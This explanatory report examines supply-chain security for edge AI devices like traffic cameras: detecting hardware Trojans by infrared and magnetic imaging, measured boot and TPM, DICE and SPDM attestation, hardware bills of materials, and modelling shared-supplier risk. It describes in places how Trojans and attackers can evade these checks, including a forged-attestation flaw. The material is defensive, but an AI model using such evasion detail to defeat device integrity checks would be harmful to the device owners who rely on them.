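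**Infrared light.** Silicon lets some infrared light through, so an infrared microscope can image the inside of a chip from the back. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang has developed a way to do this with packaged chips, but *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* notes that the images are too coarse to show individual cells. They may still help a buyer spot a counterfeit that contains the wrong piece of silicon.

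Krachenfels and colleagues obtained more detail by using an infrared laser and slightly varying the chip's supply voltage. Varying the voltage changes how much light each transistor reflects, and the change depends on whether the transistor is on or off. They stopped the chip's clock, scanned its circuits and compared the result with a scan of a trusted version. The Trojan didn't have to be active for this to work.

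In tests on three FPGAs made at 28 and 20 nm, the method could detect a change in the settings of a single logic element. On one of the 28 nm chips, two standard Trojans, one with six extra gates and another that included a counter, also produced clear differences. This makes the method promising for edge devices with FPGA accelerators, since an attacker can alter an FPGA's configuration in transit.

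Although the inspection is called "non-invasive", the researchers had to connect an outside power supply and remove components from the circuit boards, and they pried the lid off one chip with a knife after cooling it in a freezer. They believe the method would also work on ordinary chips, but did not test this. On those chips, a change to the wiring alone could go undetected if it did not affect the reflected light.

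**Magnetic fields.** A quantum diamond microscope can map the magnetic fields that currents create in a chip. A laboratory places a thin diamond on the chip and shines a green laser on the diamond, which makes tiny defects in it glow red. The defects' response to microwaves shows the strength of the field at each point. Ashok and colleagues could map an area of 3.7 by 3.7 millimetres at once, with pixels about 6 micrometres wide. At the density of the 28 nm chip described above, one pixel would cover about 55 cells.

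The researchers used the method to search for Trojans in an FPGA after opening its package. Their software averaged 87% accuracy on large standard Trojans. It was less reliable on a set that included smaller ones, where it failed to detect the Trojan in 37% of the measurements taken with one present.

Ashok and colleagues report that they could detect a trigger as small as 0.5% of the circuit's logic. This claim is based on one Trojan, which they left out of their average accuracy and whose trigger lay outside the area under the diamond. By one of their measures, this Trojan's magnetic map differed from the clean circuit's by only 4%. The parameter-replacing Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built would be even harder to detect, because it makes up only 0.24% of its accelerator.

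The researchers took all of these measurements on a single FPGA, which they reconfigured with and without each Trojan. This avoided the normal variation between chips that makes power comparisons difficult. The method would need to work across many separate chips before a factory could use it to identify altered ones.

More recent work has tested real products but has not looked for Trojans in them. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) examined two Apple A12 chip packages taken from iPhones, one working and one with an electrical fault. The A12 includes an AI accelerator. In the faulty package, the microscope showed current flowing to a single point, where an X-ray scan then revealed a crack.

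The researchers all worked for QuantumDiamonds, the company that makes the microscope. They had to remove the packages from the phones, rewire them, and polish the back of one. The test shows that the method can find faults in a modern phone chip, but it doesn't show whether the method can find a Trojan there, because a short circuit that diverts current through a package is much easier to see than a few extra gates.

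### Two gaps for edge AI

The chips in these experiments are older than most current edge AI hardware. Puschner and colleagues tested nodes down to 28 nm and Krachenfels and colleagues down to 20 nm, while the eight edge chips listed earlier use nodes from 16 nm to 4 nm. Smaller cells are harder to photograph, and a speck of dust covers more of them.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common at smaller nodes. This is plausible but uncertain, because they studied only one library at each node. Average similarity barely changed between 90 and 40 nm and then rose at 28 nm, so the trend depends on the 28 nm library. A foundry's 5 nm cells could be easier or harder to tell apart, and assessing that library directly would be much more useful than extrapolating.

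Chip companies also rarely give customers the layout, because a competitor could use it to copy the chip. A camera company without the layout could pay specialists to work out the circuit from microscope images, but the specialists would then have to decide which of its millions of cells belonged there. Comparing several chips with each other would be easier and could reveal one that differed from the rest, but it would miss a Trojan that was in all of them.

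The chip company is in a much better position to inspect its products because it has the layout and one inspection could benefit every customer. A camera company could ask whether an independent laboratory has compared chips from regular production with the layout, how it chose the chips, which nodes its method covers and how it handled lookalike cells. The laboratory could keep the layout confidential and publish only its methods and results.

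Such a report would help against a dishonest foundry employee, but not if the chip company or one of its suppliers had put the Trojan in the layout, because the chip would then match the layout. The camera company could still compare the accelerator's outputs with those of a software version, using unusual images and temperatures as well as normal ones. This would be a weaker check for rare triggers, but it would not depend on the supplier's files.

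## Can a device prove which hardware and firmware it runs?

Unlike microscope inspection, attestation can cover every device in use. Each device reports which firmware it has started and signs the report with a secret key. This is good evidence about the firmware if the part that measures and signs is sound. It is much weaker evidence about the circuits, because a chip with a hardware Trojan can still run the correct firmware.

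### Recording each stage of start-up

Secure boot blocks code without a valid signature, while measured boot only records the code that is loaded. In measured boot, each stage calculates a hash of the next one before handing over control. This hash, called a measurement, is a short number that depends on every byte of the file. Some devices use both methods. NVIDIA's *fTPM Boot Flow* describes a design for Jetson modules that measures the bootloaders, firmware and operating system core, and relies on secure boot to protect its keys.

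The record sits in a platform configuration register. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only add a measurement, which updates the register as follows:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The register resets to a fixed value, usually zero, only when the device restarts.

Suppose an attacker replaces the junction camera's operating system. The bootloader hashes the malicious system before running it, so its hash is already recorded in the register when the attacker's code starts. That code can add more measurements but can't remove the measurement of itself. Restarting the camera would clear the register, but the bootloader would then measure the malicious system again.

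### One changed byte

Real devices use hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number. For simplicity, this example instead writes the input as one long number, divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the camera's bootloader has only three bytes, 012, 200 and 007, and its operating system also has three, 101, 045 and 230.

The bootloader's measurement is the remainder of 12,200,007, which is 715. The operating system's measurement is the remainder of 101,045,230, which is 277. The register starts at 000. Joining 000 and 715 gives 000715, whose remainder is 715. Joining 715 and 277 gives 715277, whose remainder is 428.

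| | Bootloader measurement | Register after first stage | Operating system measurement | Final register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved files | 715 | 715 | 277 | 428 |
| Bootloader's last byte changed to 008 | 716 | 716 | 277 | 431 |

The operating system is the same in both rows, but the final values differ because each depends on every measurement. The order also matters, so adding the two approved measurements in reverse would give 549.

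An attacker who changed the bootloader could easily cheat the toy function by adjusting the operating system until its measurement was 274, which would bring the register back to 428. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

### From a register to a signed answer

The register and the signing key usually belong to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or protected firmware that does the same job. To check the junction camera, the town's server, acting as the verifier, would go through these steps:

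1. The server sends the camera a random number that it has never used before.
2. The camera signs that number together with its register values.
3. The server checks the signature, the random number and the certificate that ties the key to this particular camera.
4. The server compares the register values with reference values for approved firmware.
5. If they match, the server lets the camera join the network or sends it the key to decrypt its AI model.

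Without a fresh random number, an altered camera could replay an answer from before the alteration. If the server accepted any genuine key, the altered camera could also forward the question to an unaltered one and return its answer.

A wrong register value doesn't show which file changed, so devices also keep a log of every measurement. The server can recalculate the register value from the log. If the result matches the signed value, nobody has edited the log, and the server can search it for the unfamiliar entry. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* tells developers to read this log for the later stages of start-up, and provides a script that calculates the expected value for the early stages from the boot files.

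### DICE for small devices

A cheap sensor may have no room or budget for TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), from an industry standards body, describes an alternative called DICE. It combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of the first code that runs after DICE:

device identifier = H(secret || H(first code))

After a reset, DICE reads the secret, hashes the first code and calculates the identifier. It then blocks access to the secret until the next reset, erases any copies from memory, passes the identifier to the first code and starts it. The device can derive its signing and encryption keys from that identifier.

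If an attacker replaces the first code, the device calculates a different identifier. The malicious code can't calculate the old identifier because it can't read the secret. The device may still start, but it can't sign as the approved version or decrypt data protected with the old keys. Two cameras with identical code also have different keys, because their secrets differ.

DICE suits small devices because it needs little more than a hash function, storage for the device's secret and a circuit that locks the storage. It can also be extended to later stages of start-up. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* explains how Android gives each piece of firmware an identity that depends on the secret and the firmware loaded.

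A legitimate update to the first code also changes the identifier, so the manufacturer has to certify new keys. The manufacturer can reduce this work by keeping that code small and updating it only rarely. The code also has to protect the identifier, because anyone who obtained it could impersonate the device.

### What SPDM, Caliptra, OpenTitan and platform certificates add

A report from the camera's main chip may not cover the firmware in its network chip. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines messages that two components can use to check each other. The main chip can request the network chip's certificate, challenge it to prove that it holds the matching key, and request signed measurements of its firmware. The reply can also show that a component is in a debugging mode that exposes its keys, and the specification advises against trusting a component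 in that state.

SPDM delivers this evidence, but the camera company decides how the main chip should respond to an unknown hash. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

**Caliptra** is an open-source root-of-trust circuit that chip companies can build into an SoC. According to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 presentation *Caliptra*, the SoC sends the circuit measurements of the code and settings it starts with, and Caliptra stores and signs them using keys based on DICE. Caliptra can also require both the manufacturer and the device's owner to sign firmware. A camera maker then could not install an update without approval from the town that owns the camera. The founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to the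 same presentation.

**OpenTitan** offers open designs for complete root-of-trust chips and for a version built into a larger chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) reports that the first standalone chip, Earl Grey, is in mass production and ships in Chromebooks. Its successor will add hardware protection against memory errors and more encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Developers expect to work on that design into the first half of 2027.

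Anyone can check an open design for mistakes, but that doesn't show that the foundry manufactured it unaltered. OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor, for which Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor by swapping two or three cells in the layout. Those swaps wouldn't appear in the published source code.

A platform certificate is a manufacturer's signed statement of which roots of trust a finished device contains. It can also list each component's maker, model and serial number. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026) notes that this list can help meet calls for a hardware bill of materials. Trusted Computing Group explains that a supplementary "delta" certificate can record later changes by an integrator or reseller.

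### Support in edge AI products

NVIDIA's newer Jetson modules have the clearest documented support for proving which hardware and firmware they run. *Firmware TPM* covers the AGX Thor, AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano series, but not the TX2 and Xavier modules that NVIDIA is withdrawing early. The firmware TPM runs in a protected area of the main processor, so the camera company needs no extra chip. NVIDIA says this TPM lets a remote server verify an Orin device's state.

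A camera with a supported module offers attestation only if the camera company sets up keys for each device, runs a verifier or lets customers run one, and supplies reference values for every firmware version. A town should therefore ask for a demonstration on the finished camera.

Some products use a firmware TPM for purposes other than proving which firmware they run. Texas Instruments' *Linux SDK for AM62L*, a development kit for a small processor, covers signed start-up and file encryption with a firmware TPM. Encryption can protect data on a stolen device, but a buyer would still have to ask whether an outside server can check the device's firmware.

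In October 2026, the Trusted Computing Group described another option, SEC-TPM, a firmware TPM from its member SecEdge. It helps encrypt an AI application and tie it to one device. Protected software then checks and decrypts the application before it runs. The group promotes TPMs and gives no test results, so its description shows that the product exists but doesn't establish how well it resists attack.

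The other technologies are more common in larger computers. Caliptra's specification targets data-centre chips, and the customer product named as using OpenTitan is a laptop. NVIDIA's device attestation guide (NVIDIA, 2025) describes support for SPDM 1.1, an older version, for collecting measurements from the company's network equipment. A chip company could use any of these technologies in an edge AI module, but these examples don't show that one has.

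### Comparing delivered machines with their certificates

NIST and several manufacturers tested platform certificates on laptops and servers between the factory and everyday use. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST SP 1800-34; Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes machines from Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Lenovo.

The manufacturer first lists the machine's components in a signed certificate tied to the machine's TPM. When the machine arrives, an administrator gets the certificate from the machine's storage or, for some Intel-based systems, from a website. Software checks the manufacturer's signature, scans the machine and compares the parts it finds with those on the list. The guide recommends keeping the machine on an isolated network until it passes these checks.

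The project also checked Seagate hard drives. The software had each drive sign a timestamp, which showed that the drive held a key certified by Seagate. The software then requested signed hashes of the drive's firmware, using 16 fresh random bytes to prevent replay.

Boyens and colleagues tested the system with deliberate mismatches. The check correctly failed when they gave an Intel-based machine the data file for a different machine, and again when they supplied the wrong platform certificate. They imitated a component swap by changing the virtual hardware of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), and the monitoring system raised an error. In a separate demonstration, removing an HP laptop's cover disabled the laptop until an administrator unlocked it.

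These results show that the system detects when a machine's reported parts differ from the list, but they provide little evidence about whether it would catch an attacker who tries to fool it. Boyens and colleagues state that their analysis was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which experts play the attacker. A substitute part that copied the original's model and serial number could pass a simple comparison. The Seagate drives would be harder to imitate because a fake would also need a secret key.

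Software can't identify many parts. A certificate can list a camera's two-cent transistor, for example, but software can't check who made it. A certificate is also reliable only if the manufacturer is honest. Whoever made Hezbollah's pagers could have signed a consistent certificate for the battery packs with explosives inside.

The check also fails after an ordinary repair, such as replacing a memory board, until someone updates the certificate. To make these updates, the project used delta certificates, uploaded the new configuration to Intel, or had Dell's technicians create a new list for Dell to sign. A town with hundreds of cameras would need a similar process.

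The project did not cover edge devices, and some of its software was not yet a commercial product in 2022. Boyens and colleagues suggested using DICE and SPDM to extend the approach to components without a TPM.

### When a correct answer is misleading

All these methods depend on a root of trust that measures correctly and keeps its key secret. A factory insider who copied a camera's attestation key could sign a report that passes verification, whatever firmware the device runs. With DICE, the manufacturer may know the device's secret, depending on how it loaded the secret, and the identifier does not reflect changes to DICE itself. Similarly, until a new specification came out in 2025, users could only assume that a TPM was running the expected firmware, according to Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025).

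A flaw in the root of trust can have the same effect as a dishonest maker. In some versions of Caliptra, an attacker who already controlled other firmware could change code after the check while attestation kept reporting the approved hash, according to OSV's vulnerability record *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026).

**Reference values** usually come from the vendor. If someone slips malicious code into the camera company's firmware before release, the company will publish the hash of the malicious version, and every camera will match it. The town could record its own values from a new camera, but this would only detect later changes. An independent laboratory could do better by compiling the source code itself and checking that it gets the same hash, though few suppliers give outsiders all the source code. Common formats make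 reference values easier to exchange, and OpenPRoT, an open root-of-trust project, refers to a draft internet standard for this called CoRIM.

**Accelerator firmware** may be missing from the record. For Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's script calculates an expected register value from five boot files, none labelled as accelerator firmware. A later stage may measure that firmware separately, so the camera company needs to check. Microsoft warns that owners also have to trust the drivers for graphics processors and NPUs, and these components' direct access to memory, which ordinary security tools can't monitor.

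Approved firmware can also load a poisoned AI model, so Microsoft recommends asking for evidence of who built the model and on what system, as well as evidence about the device that runs it.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the code is safe. A Jetson module with the start-up flaw that ONEKEY found could still have reported the correct hash. Attestation could reveal ONEKEY's attack only if the device also measured the altered settings file, and the DICE specification makes measuring settings optional.

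A hardware Trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues built leaves every file unchanged, so hashes can't reveal it. SPDM's "hardware identity" identifies a particular device, but it doesn't show that the device's circuits match their design.

Measurements can also go out of date if an attacker alters a running model, as Eclypsium's researchers did. A new signature wouldn't reveal the change if the device's register still held only the values from start-up. The device would have to measure the model again while running, using a component the attacker couldn't control.

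In 2025, researchers with physical access defeated some attestation schemes. This matters more for edge devices because strangers can often reach them. CHIPS Alliance notes that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate root-of-trust chip by putting a device on the connection between chips. Building the root of trust into the SoC makes this harder, but Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package.

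### Checking a device that is offline

A camera without an internet connection can still answer a nearby verifier, such as a server on the town's closed network or a technician's laptop. The verifier needs the camera's certificate and an up-to-date list of approved firmware, which the technician can bring in a signed file. With an old list, the verifier would reject a new security update and accept a version that researchers have since found to be unsafe.

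The camera can also enforce some rules without a verifier. The camera company can encrypt the AI model so that the TPM releases the key only when its registers hold approved values. DICE can do something similar, because changing the first code that runs changes the keys. In either case, changed firmware can't decrypt the model. The company must plan updates carefully, or legitimate new firmware will be locked out too.

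Microsoft recommends granting permission to use sensitive data as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. It also recommends that devices postpone risky AI operations when the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. A technician could renew the lease on a disconnected camera at each visit.

A shorter lease limits how long an altered camera can keep using its keys, but it requires more frequent visits. If a technician visits every 90 days and each lease lasts 100, a camera altered the day after a visit could keep using its keys for 89 days until the next check, or 99 if the technician never came. A seven-day lease would cut this to less than a week, but the town would have to visit every camera weekly. The camera also needs a reliable clock, since an attacker who could turn the clock back could extend the lease.

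If an expired lease switched off the AI model, a delayed technician could leave the camera unable to raise an alarm. The town might instead let the lease control access to stored footage and other systems on the network, and keep local alarms running while staff investigate.

### What if the buyer distrusts the chip's designer?

A designer who wanted to deceive customers could build a root of trust that always reports the approved hash. Rival governments would face this problem if they had to check each other's use of AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, examines ways to carry out such checks.

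One proposal is to scan a chip's layout and check that it matches the published code for its design. This would combine an open design such as OpenTitan with laboratory imaging, although the imaging would have the same trouble with lookalike cells and modern nodes. Baker and colleagues also call for thoroughly vetted open-source circuits for secure boot, tamper protection and encryption of data in use. Chip companies would then have to adopt those circuits, and owners might have to replace older chips.

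Other proposals leave the suspect chip in place and add equipment that both sides have vetted. A network tap could copy the data passing between chips and check it against what the operator claims to be running. Sensors could measure power use, and a separate trusted computer could repeat part of the work to check the results.

Baker and colleagues designed these methods for data centres with thousands of AI chips. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and that attackers will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research advances. A guarded room full of servers is also easier to equip with sensors than hundreds of street cameras.

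Repeating part of an edge AI camera's work would mean comparing its accelerator's outputs with those of a software version while the camera is in use. A recorder between the image sensor and the accelerator could save random frames for this comparison. The recorder should choose the frames, because an altered camera could leave out the ones that would expose it.

This would test the accelerator on real scenes, including any that contained an attacker's trigger. But the chance of catching a rare trigger depends on how many frames the recorder saves. If a trigger appears in 50 frames, about five seconds of video at ten frames a second, saving one frame in 1,000 at random gives a chance of:

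1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

Saving one frame in 20 raises the chance to about 92%, but produces 43,200 images per camera each day. At 100 kilobytes an image, the town would have to store, process and protect 4.3 gigabytes of street footage per camera each day.

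## How can a buyer discover hidden dependence on one supplier?

Attestation can show that a camera runs the right firmware, but not whether its maker will be able to build a replacement next year. A camera company that buys modules from two vendors may unknowingly depend on one supplier if both vendors use the same foundry, memory maker, packaging plant or firmware supplier. A failure at that supplier can affect both vendors. Companies call their direct suppliers the first tier, those suppliers' own suppliers the second tier, and so on. Shared suppliers are hardest to spot in the lower tiers, where the camera company has no contracts and often no information.

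The Nexperia dispute exposed carmakers' hidden dependence on one supplier. Daily Sabah cites a person briefed on the matter as saying that four large car-parts makers, Bosch, Aumovio, ZF and Hella, had been days away from halting some production. Hella said its supply chain had remained stable. A carmaker that had split an order between Bosch and ZF could have found both short of the same parts.

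Spending on a supplier is also a poor guide to how much a product depends on it. S&P Global (2025) put Nexperia's share of the market for simple car chips at about 5% by revenue but much higher by number of parts. A company that ranked its suppliers by spending would probably have placed Nexperia near the bottom.

### Many companies don't know who made their chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed companies that put older types of chip into cars, medical devices, consumer goods and other products, asking whether Chinese-owned foundries had made any of those chips. Its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, published in December 2024, covers 97 companies with nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue. Their products contained more than a sixth of the world's chips by value. Of the companies, 44% could not tell whether they used chips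 from Chinese foundries, 38% said they did, and 17% could say they did not.

BIS estimated that Chinese foundries made just 2.8% of the chips in these companies' products. Yet products that brought in 66% of the companies' revenue contained, or probably contained, at least one. Both figures can be true because most products contain many chips. If each chip had an independent 2.8% chance of coming from a Chinese foundry, the chance that a product with 40 chips contained at least one would be:

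1 − 0.972⁴⁰ ≈ 68%

Almost all of these chips came from American or European designers, so the brand on the chip would not have revealed the foundry.

The 2.8% estimate depends heavily on three large companies, which used 80% of the Chinese-made chips. The 44% figure is more robust because it counts each company once. The survey didn't cover advanced AI chips, but an AI camera also contains many older chips. The survey question was also fairly easy, since a company can know that a chip is Chinese without knowing which foundry made it. For defence products with known or suspected Chinese-made chips, companies could name the foundry in only 23% of cases.

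GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, suggests that even very powerful buyers struggle to trace their lower-tier suppliers. It describes the Pentagon's five-year effort to trace suppliers for the F-35 fighter jet. By April 2025, officials knew the country of origin for first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of the jet's 40,000 parts, but for less than 10% of the companies that supplied components and raw materials for those parts.

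The government's purchasing database was little help in revealing hidden dependence on suppliers. It listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 contracts, although some of the jets contained Chinese magnets.

Smaller manufacturers have the same problem. DroneXL reports that Adam Bry, chief executive of the American drone maker Skydio, said in June 2026 that Chinese content is practically impossible to trace beyond the first tier of suppliers. In July, the White House's *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains* (2026) ordered rules that would require defence contractors to map critical supply chains down to raw materials.

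### What a hardware bill of materials contains

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) is a structured list of a product's physical components and their makers. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, sets out a voluntary format. It sorts the information into seven groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, date, product it describes |
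| Finished product | Hardware and firmware versions |
| Companies | Product maker, backup maker, component maker |
| Locations | Headquarters, factories, packaging and test plants |
| Component identity | Part number, type, description |
| Component details | Version, link to specifications |
| Production | Share bought from each supplier, delivery time, quantity, chip node |

The format has separate fields for the company that sells a chip, the factory that makes it, and the plant that packages and tests it. A single "country of origin" field could hide a weak point such as Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant.

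CISA recommends a separate parts list for each assembly. The camera company would list the module as one part, and the module vendor would supply a list of the module's SoC, memory and power chips. The camera company could then join the two lists by part number. It can write its own list from its design and purchasing records but needs its suppliers' help with the others.

Suppliers may refuse to share component details. One company told BIS that some suppliers treat these details as trade secrets, and that buying through distributors makes tracing even harder. As a compromise, both module vendors could give their lists to an independent assessor, who would tell the camera company only which suppliers the vendors have in common.

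Some drone makers publish partial lists of their component suppliers. Freefly's *Astro w Doodle Labs NDAA Component Origin Compliance* (2024) gives a supplier and country for the parts of one of its drones. The flight controller comes from Taiwan and the radio from Singapore. But those entries don't identify who made the chips inside, so a buyer can't use them to tell whether the two parts depend on the same foundry.

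In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring companies that apply for device certification to provide signed lists of the hardware and software in their devices. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) estimates that a hardware list, or HBOM, could cost up to $10,000 per type of device. That would add $1 to the price of each camera if a company made 10,000, but $100 if it made 100.

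The FCC also estimates that about half of the equipment submitted to it already meets the proposed requirements. This is hard to reconcile with the BIS survey, because the proposal would require companies to state where every component was produced, and many don't know this for their chips. The FCC asked companies for evidence on both estimates.

### Comparing the list with a dismantled device

An HBOM can be wrong by mistake or on purpose, so a buyer needs to compare it with a real device. The Pentagon does this for its Blue List of approved drones. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*, six recognised assessors take drones apart and check the components against the manufacturer's list. They have found counterfeits, Chinese parts and chips with their markings wiped off. The article doesn't say how many drones had these problems, so it's unclear how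 often the lists are wrong.

An engineer can dismantle a camera to read part numbers, count components and spot any that are missing from the list. Identifying the foundry is much harder. Companies told BIS that often nothing visible on a chip shows who made it or where, so the buyer usually has to rely on the chip company to name the foundry. A platform certificate can automate some of the comparison between the device and the list, but only for parts that software can identify.

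A buyer who takes apart one camera also learns nothing about later changes. CISA designed its format to describe a product at the time of sale and left updates for future work. A buyer could require notice whenever a supplier changes, and open a camera from a later batch to check.

Shared firmware can be easier to find, because identical code or keys in two products suggest a common supplier. Binarly found the same test key in hundreds of products. CISA's format names only the company that provides a component's firmware, so buyers also need a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the programs and libraries in that firmware.

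### Finding single points of failure

A company can then turn the lists into a graph, in which lines connect each product or part to the suppliers it needs. Some parts are alternatives. The junction camera, for example, can use either module A or module B, but each module needs both an SoC and memory. To find single points of failure, the company removes one supplier at a time from the graph and checks whether it could still build the camera.

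Suppose the camera company has approved two modules and obtained these invented details:

| What the camera needs | With module A | With module B |
|---|---|---|
| SoC design | Designer C | Designer D |
| SoC manufacture | Foundry F | Foundry F |
| SoC packaging | Plant P | Plant Q |
| Memory | Maker M or N | Maker M |
| Image sensor | Maker S | Maker S |
| Network chip firmware | Vendor V | Vendor V |

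If Plant P closes, the company can use module B. If Maker M stops production, module A can use memory from Maker N. But losing Foundry F or Maker S would stop production of the camera, so each is a single point of failure. Sharing a foundry is realistic, since Samsung makes both NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Rockchip's RK3588.

Vendor V poses a different kind of risk. The camera company already has the firmware file, so it could keep building cameras for a while if Vendor V closed. But a flaw in that firmware would affect every camera, and there might be nobody left to fix it. The company should also ask which supplier's mistake could affect all its products.

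Removing suppliers in pairs reveals further weaknesses. Losing Plant P and Maker M together would stop both modules, although neither loss would do so alone. A product with 200 suppliers has 19,900 possible pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

A backup supplier may also be too small. If Maker M normally provides 90% of the memory for module A, Maker N may not be able to replace it quickly. CISA's framework has fields for each supplier's share and delivery time, which help a buyer check for this. It also has fields for latitude and longitude, which could reveal that two separate companies have factories in the same earthquake zone.

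Inconsistent names can hide the dependence that the graph should reveal. CISA gives the example of ASE, a chip packaging company that also appears in records as ASE Technology Holding Co and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. If one module vendor's list uses "ASE" and the other uses the full name, the graph will show two suppliers instead of one. Someone has to match names, part numbers and parent companies before the test is of much use.

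### Two vendors with one foundry

A simple calculation shows how much a shared supplier matters. Suppose each of two module vendors has a 2% chance a year of failing for reasons of its own. They share a foundry that has a 3% chance of failing, and all these failures are independent. Both modules become unavailable if the foundry fails, or if it keeps working and both vendors fail:

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02² ≈ 3.04%

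If each vendor had its own foundry with the same 3% risk, a vendor could supply modules only if it and its foundry both kept working. The chance that both vendors would be unable to deliver in the same year is:

(1 − 0.98 × 0.97)² ≈ 0.24%

The shared foundry therefore makes a joint failure about 12 times as likely. The table compares this with other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all supply in a year | Chance in ten years |
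|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 4.94% | 39.7% |
| Two vendors, one foundry | 3.04% | 26.6% |
| Three vendors, one foundry | 3.00% | 26.3% |
| Two vendors, two foundries | 0.24% | 2.4% |

Adding a third vendor barely reduces a company's risk if that vendor uses the same foundry as the first two. The risk can't fall below that of a supplier all the vendors need, however many vendors the company adds.

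The probabilities are invented, and separate foundries are rarely fully independent. If a war or earthquake had a 1% chance each year of stopping both, the risk with two foundries would rise from 0.24% to 1.24%, still well below the risk with a shared foundry.

Separate foundries aren't always available. BIS also surveyed 22 chip suppliers about their use of Chinese foundries. For 31% of the chips they had made there, the suppliers said no other foundry was available. For a further 41%, they already used another foundry as well.

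### Is a second module worth the cost?

A module can serve as a second source only if the camera company has prepared its product to use it. The AI model may be the hardest part to prepare. Each accelerator usually needs its vendor's compiler to turn the trained model into a file for that hardware. A file from TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler, won't run on a Hailo accelerator. The company can keep the original model in an open format such as ONNX and compile it again, but the new accelerator may not support every operation in the model. If it doesn't, engineers have to change the model or run part of it on the slower main processor.

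The converted model may also give different answers, because accelerators round numbers and compress parameters differently. Little public data exists on how much accuracy changes or what the conversion costs, so a company would need to run its own trial.

Detecting a small loss of accuracy takes a lot of images. Suppose the old module is right and the new one wrong on 2% of images, while the reverse happens on 1%, so the new module is one percentage point less accurate. The company would need about 2,400 labelled images for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. That many images are easy to collect for ordinary traffic but hard to collect for rare scenes, such as a person lying in the road. The company should therefore keep its labelled test images from the start.

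As with the Jetson withdrawals, the company may also have to redesign the board and get the camera approved again. A connector standard that several vendors support, such as SMARC, can reduce the redesign work. But the company will still have to update and secure two sets of firmware for as long as it uses both modules.

The benefit of a second module depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose a year without modules would cost the camera company $2 million. Given the probabilities in the table, a second vendor would reduce the expected loss by about $38,000 a year if it used the same foundry as the first, and by about $94,000 if it used a separate one. If preparing the second module cost $200,000, or $40,000 a year over five years, only the vendor with the separate foundry would be worth adding. A $10,000 HBOM that showed whether the two vendors shared a foundry would therefore be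 well worth buying.

Simple parts are a better place to start. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* notes that Nexperia's parts are easier to replace than an SoC, although a customer would probably need several suppliers to replace them all. But Milan Rosina, an analyst at Yole Group, points out that production flows and certifications aren't standardised even when the part is. A camera company can test a second make of transistor while designing the board, when the change costs very little.

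Besides shortages, trust or compliance problems are a reason to prepare an alternative supplier. In the small study by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of participating organisations had changed vendors because of such problems.

### Stockpiles and final orders

A stock of finished modules protects the camera company even from suppliers it doesn't know about, because those suppliers have already done their work. But the protection lasts only as long as the stock. If the company has enough modules for three months and needs nine months to switch to another vendor, it will still lose six months of production. According to S&P Global, distributors' stocks of Nexperia parts similarly gave carmakers time to find and approve replacements.

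Companies often fail to keep chip reserves. Julie Boote, a car industry analyst quoted by The Jerusalem Post, had expected carmakers to hold several months of chips after the previous shortage. Stockpiling can make a shortage worse if everyone starts at once, as S&P Global Mobility says happened in 2021. Building a reserve while parts are plentiful is safer and usually cheaper.

When a vendor announces a final order date, as NVIDIA's resellers did for older Jetson modules, the company has to guess its needs for years ahead. A standard rule weighs the cost of each missing module against that of each leftover one. The company should buy enough that the chance of meeting all demand equals:

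cost of a missing module ÷ (cost of a missing module + cost of a leftover module)

If a missing module costs $900 in lost profit and a leftover one wastes $300, the result is 900 ÷ (900 + 300), or 75%. If the company's demand is normally distributed with a mean of 2,000 modules and a standard deviation of 400, it should order about 2,270.

### What open designs change

An open design can remove dependence on a chip's designer, because another company can legally continue from the published files if the designer closes or withdraws the chip. In the example with one vendor, if an open design removed the vendor's entire 2% risk, the yearly chance of losing supply would fall only from 4.94% to 3%, because the foundry could still fail.

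In practice, the 2% would not disappear completely. A new company would still have to adapt the design to a foundry's process. At a modern node, that can cost millions of dollars, far more than a maker of a few thousand cameras could afford. An open design helps such a maker mainly if several vendors already sell compatible chips.

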